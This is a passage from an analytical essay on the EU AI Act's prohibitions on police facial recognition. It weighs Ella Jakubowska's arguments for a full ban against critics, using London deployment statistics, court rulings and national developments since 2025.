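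### The rules since 2025

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission issued its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which explain how it interprets the prohibitions but are not binding. A year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any action to enforce them. According to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026.

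That report was the first annual review of whether the list of bans needs to change. Most of the governments that took part saw no need to change it, mainly because they had little experience with the list. The Commission also received 547 responses to a public consultation, and slightly more than a tenth of them proposed new bans. Many of the suggestions on biometrics were to extend the ban on emotion recognition, particularly to migration. The Commission answered that there was no evidence yet that the high-risk rules were insufficient, and deferred the matter for further monitoring.

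Those high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left the biometric bans alone but delayed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These systems include biometric ones, so police do not yet need the authorisation the Act will require to search recorded footage with them. Forces that already own the software may have until 2 August 2030, the date Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives for systems intended for public authorities to comply. Until the rules apply, the Act will have had the least effect on searches of recorded footage, which are the most common use of facial recognition by European police.

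### Jakubowska's verdict

In May 2024 Jakubowska wrote for EDRi that the bans were "full of holes" and that the Act took a step towards legalising live facial recognition in public, which no EU country had explicitly allowed before. In Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*, she said that the national security exclusion gave countries and companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and that the Act should not become a model for the rest of the world.

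The phrase "full of holes" is accurate. Jakubowska's claim about legalisation is only partly right, because the Act does not authorise any police force to use the technology. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer whom Maggiore and colleagues interviewed, is very critical of governments' use of algorithms, but he rejected the idea that exceptions make things legal, since national constitutions still apply. Her claim is stronger as a political prediction, because a government that wants live facial recognition can now copy the conditions from EU law and call them European standards.

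She also welcomed the Act's acceptance that some uses of AI are incompatible with a democratic society and should be banned by law, which industry and conservative lawmakers had opposed. She hoped this would set a precedent, and there is some evidence that it did, at least within the EU. The Digital Omnibus, which otherwise mostly postponed or relaxed rules, added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. Neither concerns biometric surveillance, but legislators are now evidently willing to add to the list of bans. Because countries have to legislate before their police can use the exceptions, she also wanted campaigners to keep the loopholes out of national laws.

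### Other explanations

The European Data Protection Supervisor has the strongest competing claim to the credit. Within days of the April 2021 draft, he called for a ban on biometric recognition in public spaces that would cover companies as well as the police, and gait and voice as well as faces, which was almost the campaign's position. In its later letter to Parliament, the campaign could therefore cite an EU authority for most of its demands, and lawmakers who wanted a ban could cite him without mentioning the campaign. EDRi had demanded a ban while he still favoured a moratorium, but there is no good evidence that it persuaded him.

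The ban also depended on Renew joining the left and the Greens. It came under threat when the EPP, according to press reports that Jakubowska cited, began to court conservative voters before the 2024 elections. In November 2022, Hahn said that only Germany opposed the plans in the Council, and that it did so because of its coalition agreement. The citizens' initiative did best in Germany, so the campaign could conceivably have had some influence there, but the Greens and the Free Democrats had their own reasons to distrust surveillance. Austria later joined Germany's resistance, but this was not enough to change the Council's position.

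Independent research does not separate these causes. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on the bans, notes that the final Act contains more prohibitions than the draft. The chapter jointly credits the data protection authorities, the EU's Economic and Social Committee, AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and Access Now, without specifying what each contributed.

In *What Survives Legalisation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) compared responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with the final Act. He found that ideas about oversight and administrative responsibility survived better than broad moral or strategic claims, and suggested that lawmaking filters out whatever officials cannot turn into workable duties. He measured how well the ideas matched the law, not who had influence. His explanation fits the safeguards in Article 5, such as authorisation and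 registration, but not the defeat of the full ban, which failed because the governments would not accept it. A ban without exceptions is easier to write than one with three exceptions and a page of conditions, and Parliament had already written one for live identification.

There is less evidence about Jakubowska's own part. She wrote EDRi's guide for lawmakers, which included a proposed amendment, while the committees were still negotiating. The guide may have helped members who already wanted a ban to defend it. But Tudorache did not mention her when he explained why he changed his mind, and the campaign credited the coalition with that change.

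## The dispute over a full ban

Jakubowska argued for a full ban in two Euronews articles in 2023, one on live identification and one, written with two Amnesty International colleagues, on recorded footage. She made four claims: that police cannot look for one person without scanning everybody, that exceptions spread, that safeguards cannot remedy the violation of a right, and that the technology is unreliable, discriminatory and unproven. These claims do not depend on one another, and not all of them support a permanent ban.

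Her critics mostly argue against the ban in general. The law lecturer Asress Gikay makes the most detailed case, but Gikay (2023) blames "campaigners" and civil society organisations without naming Jakubowska or EDRi.

### Scanning everyone to find one person

Jakubowska wrote that there is "simply no way" to search for a suspect with live facial recognition without scanning everyone present. This is correct, but people disagree about whether a scan that finds nothing harms the person scanned.

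Gikay thinks the harm is small. He argues that the software British police use deletes the biometric data of people who do not match, and that people seldom do anything very private in the places where police use it. Campaigners also complain that nobody can refuse the scan. Gikay (2025), in *Policing Facial Recognition*, answered that "policing by consent", a British doctrine from 1829, requires the community to support its police but does not require each passer-by to agree to each operation. Most ordinary CCTV would also fail a test of individual consent.

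The comparison with CCTV is imperfect, because an ordinary camera records people walking past, while a camera with a watchlist checks whether each of them is wanted. Deleting the data afterwards limits how the police can use it later, but everyone has already been checked. ITPro's *EU privacy watchdogs call for facial recognition ban in public spaces* reports that the heads of the EU's two data protection bodies called such checks in public spaces "the end of anonymity in those places".

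Jakubowska also wrote that research had "proven" a severe chilling effect, meaning that people avoid lawful activities because they feel watched. "Proven" is too strong. Gikay points out that about two million people went to London's Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, where police used live facial recognition. Attendance figures don't show who stayed at home, but they make a large effect at that event unlikely. Gikay accepts that the effect is a real concern at political protests, and perhaps in minority communities that the police watch closely. This concession is significant because Jakubowska and colleagues were writing about such situations: joining a protest, speaking to a journalist, or seeking an abortion where it is a crime.

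### Whether exceptions spread

Jakubowska argued that lawmakers cannot allow a little biometric mass surveillance "without opening the floodgates". As an example, she wrote that Serbia's government had twice used the exceptions in the Commission's draft AI Act to try to legalise thousands of Huawei cameras with facial recognition.

Serbia is a weak example. It is not an EU member, so the Act does not bind it, and at least one of its government's two attempts failed. The government probably wanted the cameras anyway and found the EU's wording convenient. Gikay responds to such warnings in general by arguing that human rights law already forbids surveillance at will, and that legislators can close loopholes when they find them.

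A better argument for Jakubowska's claim is that a city that has paid for cameras to use in rare emergencies will be tempted to use them on ordinary days. In Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed between the EDPS*, Xabier Lareo of the European Data Protection Supervisor's office raised the possibility of "mission-creep" once authorities have built a system, even one meant for finding missing children or preventing terrorist attacks.

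This has happened in London, where the Metropolitan Police started with cameras on vans. It then ran a pilot in Croydon with cameras on existing street furniture, which officers monitored remotely. The force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* describes a planned expansion to the West End. In November 2026, 100 officers were trying out handheld facial recognition, according to the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026). But London's expansion took place without a specific law on the technology. Gikay concedes that British police could use it for any crime, however minor. A supporter of the AI Act could reply that the Act's list of permitted purposes exists to prevent that.

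### Whether safeguards can cure a violation

"You cannot safeguard the violation of a fundamental human right," Jakubowska wrote. This is true, but it assumes that biometric surveillance is such a violation, which is what she needed to prove. Privacy is a qualified right. The European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both allow the state to interfere with it if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. An interference is a violation only if it fails this test, and whether it fails depends partly on the safeguards.

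Her argument can be repaired by relying on the Charter's protection of the "essence" of each right, which a government may not take away for any purpose. The two data protection heads said that such practices "may call into question the essence" of people's rights and freedoms. If the practices do take away that essence, there is no need to weigh those rights against the purpose of the surveillance. But the two heads said only "may", and the argument is harder to apply to a search by one van for an afternoon than to a permanent network across a city.

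Jasserand is more cautious in *The Future AI Act and Facial Recognition Technologies in Public Spaces*. She applies the European courts' tests of necessity to ask whether police need the technology in public or whether it is merely nice to have. On this approach, the case for a ban depends partly on facts, such as whether the police could find the same people by less intrusive means.

Courts have so far judged facial recognition by the circumstances of its use. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia, whose police had used facial recognition to identify a peaceful protester, but did not reject every use of the technology. In April 2026 a British court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. According to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court found that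 the policy complied with human rights law and contained clear and effective safeguards. The judgment does not bind EU courts, but it counts against the view that no safeguards could be enough.

A ban with exceptions could also weaken the protection that people already had. EU law let police process biometric data only where strictly necessary. Once a law lists acceptable purposes, police and judges may assume that a search for one of those purposes is necessary. The Act does not remove the older test, so the effect depends on how courts apply the Act and the test together. The full ban that Jakubowska wanted would have avoided this risk because it would have listed no acceptable purposes.

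### Errors and bias

Jakubowska called public facial recognition "notoriously unreliable and discriminatory". The main example in her article with Amnesty is the case of a man identified as Mr H. After a burglary at a French logistics company in 2019, police compared security footage with a government database of 8 million faces, and the software listed 200 possible suspects. The police picked Mr H, although no physical evidence connected him to the crime. The court refused to let his lawyer find out how the system had compiled the list, and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The article also describes two Americans whom police wrongly arrested, one of them for a robbery in a state he had never visited.

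Gikay blames such cases on bad policing. In the American case he discusses, the police ignored an alibi as well as DNA and fingerprints that did not match. By contrast, he says no officer in Britain has arrested the wrong person because of a live alert.

The two sides rely partly on evidence about different uses of the technology. The cases of Mr H and the Americans arose from searches of recorded images, where investigators work from a list of candidates. The British record concerns live cameras, where an officer can compare the person with the photograph before deciding what to do. The wrongful arrests are therefore good evidence for restricting retrospective searches, which the AI Act treats more leniently, but weaker evidence for banning live ones.

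On bias, Gikay relies on a 2023 test by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, in which 400 volunteers walked among a crowd of about 130,000. At a matching threshold of 0.56, the software produced 22 false matches for Black people and 3 for white people. The figures were 11 and 0 at 0.58, and 4 and 0 at 0.60. There were none at 0.64, the Met's usual setting. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who wrote a book on police facial recognition, object that a test with no false matches at 0.64 cannot show whether false matches at that setting would be biased. Gikay replies that the steady decline makes the conclusion reasonable. The decline shows that a higher threshold reduces false matches, but not that the remaining ones will fall equally on everyone.

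Unreliability is also the weakest basis for a permanent ban, because more accurate software would remove the objection while making it easier to track people. Someone who worries mainly about errors should support a moratorium until the technology improves.

### The case for regulation

The industry's best-known advocate in this dispute is Tony Porter, who was Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales from 2014 to 2020. Biometric Update's *Ensuring facial recognition is ‘a force for good’* reported that he then became chief privacy officer of Corsight AI, which sells facial recognition. He has experience as a regulator, but by 2023 his employer stood to lose from a ban.

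On the day Parliament voted for a ban in all circumstances, Porter said it would "protect known criminals" and "endanger innocent civilians" (Jacques, 2023, *EU’s landmark regulation of AI risks compromising public safety*). He preferred the Commission's draft, with what he called effective guardrails. In August he and Nicole Benjamin Fink argued in a Euronews opinion article, "Facial recognition technology should be regulated, but not banned", that the Commission had already proved to be an effective regulator. The Biometrics Institute, a membership organisation for users and suppliers of the technology, has also asked for unified rules on its use in public spaces in Britain, according to Biometric Update's *London police mark 1000 arrests through live facial recognition*.

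The EPP and most national governments opposed a full ban on security grounds. Bird & Bird's *Biometrics under the EU AI Act* lists the purposes at stake as finding missing children and other victims, preventing terrorist attacks and catching serious criminals. The missing child is the hardest case for Jakubowska. If someone has abducted a child and the police have her photograph, a full ban would stop them from searching for her face on live cameras, even if a judge agreed that this was the best chance of finding her.

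Jakubowska answered that a "risky and unreliable" technology might not help in an emergency, and that authorities would use the exceptions to justify running these systems almost permanently. Her second point is stronger, because a search that has to start within the hour needs cameras already in place, so even a narrow exception gives governments a reason to install them widely. Police can use vans instead of fixed cameras, but they will find the child this way only if she passes a van.

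Gikay offers the most developed alternative to a ban, which he calls incrementalism. He argues that legislators should regulate sector by sector, rely on existing law where possible, respond to evidence of actual harm, and adjust the rules as they learn more. He thought even the compromise emerging from the trilogue was too strict because its exceptions left out crimes such as money laundering and financial fraud. He still supports oversight of the police. Responding to a British government consultation, Gikay (2026) proposed an independent body to set and enforce standards and a single place for people to complain.

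Gikay wrote that because EU countries had not allowed live facial recognition, nobody could know whether it caused harm there. By the same reasoning, nobody could know that it was safe there either. Waiting for evidence before imposing a ban works well when harm is visible and a government can undo it, as with a faulty threshold, but less well when harm is hard to see, as when a protester stays at home, or hard to undo, as when a later government inherits a camera network.

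### How each side reads the London figures

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers almost 300 deployments between 6 January and 16 October 2026. Added together, they come to roughly the following:

| | Total |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned (police estimate) | 4.6 million |
| Alerts | 2,880 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 17 |
| Arrests | 1,500 |
| Alerts that led to other action | 310 |
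| Alerts that led to no action | 1,050 |

The police see these numbers as a success. They made an arrest after about half of all alerts, and the software wrongly flagged about one in 270,000 faces. With around 18,000 people on a typical watchlist, that is about one false alert for every five billion comparisons. The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, used similar figures for the previous year to argue that the technology works and that the public does not share campaigners' views.

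Opponents first point out that only about one in 3,000 of the 4.6 million scans led to an arrest, so the police checked thousands of people who had done nothing for each person they detained. Responding to the previous year's figures, Big Brother Watch (2025) said that the technology "treats millions of innocent people like suspects" and that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. However, watchlists also include offenders who must obey court conditions, and officers have no reason to arrest those they find complying.

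Accuracy claims also depend on what false alerts are compared with. Gikay complained that Big Brother Watch had called the systems over 89% inaccurate. Such figures usually measure false alerts as a share of all alerts, while the police prefer to measure them as a share of all faces scanned, which looks tiny even when most alerts are wrong. The software has improved a great deal by either measure. South West Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, and the 2026 share is about 0.6%.

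The argument about race is less settled. In the year to September 2025, eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on who walked past the cameras. Eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 1% of the time if 40% of those people were Black, and about 5% of the time if half were. The cause could be the software, or a watchlist with many Black people on it, which would give Black passers-by more chances of resembling someone. Gikay had written a month earlier that any disparity was probably negligible because errors were so rare. He is right that few people are affected, but the pattern is a good reason to keep checking.

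The police also stress that no false alert has led to an arrest, but officers held Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for 30 minutes after the system misidentified him in February 2024. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. He and Big Brother Watch challenged the Met in court. In the year to September 2025, by contrast, officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the others for less than five minutes.

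These figures don't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, or how many arrests the same officers would have made without the cameras. Results elsewhere have been much worse. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's railway police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

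The figures are also of little help in judging the exceptions in the AI Act. The Met can deploy the technology in places where missing people might be, but it did not give that reason for any deployment in the 2026 record. All were at crime hotspots or events. Scanning a shopping street for about 18,000 people would probably be illegal in the EU, where police must be looking for specific people for a listed purpose and need authorisation for each use. The London deployments therefore show that the technology can find wanted people, but not that the narrow uses the EU allows are worthwhile.

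### What has happened in the EU since 2025

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. Well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest in June anyway, and the police later said they would not fine them. The turnout suggests the threat of identification does not always keep people away, though many may have come to defy the ban.

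Hungary's law is a poor example of exceptions spreading, because attending a banned march is not among the 16 kinds of crime for which police may use live identification. Police who used it on marchers would breach Article 5. The Act counts identification after a short delay as live, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. But the ban would not apply if they searched recordings days later, and the Act's rules for such searches do not take effect until December 2027. This gap supports Jakubowska's argument that a ban on live identification alone leaves protesters exposed, although human rights law would still apply, and the Russian case suggests that Hungary would lose in court.

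The ban appears to have had a direct effect in the Czech Republic, where police had used facial recognition at Prague's main airport for years and switched it off in 2025, after Article 5 began to apply. A proposal to allow live identification at Czech airports would rely on the ban's exceptions. A law that let police look for a named terrorism suspect for a few days would fit the Act, but one that let cameras scan every passenger all year, in case someone on a list turned up, would be hard to reconcile with the requirement of strict necessity.

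Germany is the clearest case of a government using the exceptions. In July 2025, police in Frankfurt began using live facial recognition around the main railway station, under a Hesse state law that requires a judge's order. Jakubowska had predicted that exceptions would soon leave campaigners fighting such laws in all 27 member states. One German state's law is far from that outcome, and the judge's order is a safeguard the Act requires. Still, a full ban would have prevented the police in Hesse from using the technology, and a few years earlier the federal coalition had promised to rule out biometric recognition in public altogether.

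Other plans are less connected to the exceptions. Euronews reported in March 2024, before the Act became law, that Ireland wanted to give its police facial recognition. Germany's federal interior ministry has proposed letting police compare suspects' faces with online photographs, which is a retrospective search. The Act bans indiscriminate scraping, so the ministry would need a way to search the internet without building a facial recognition database from it.
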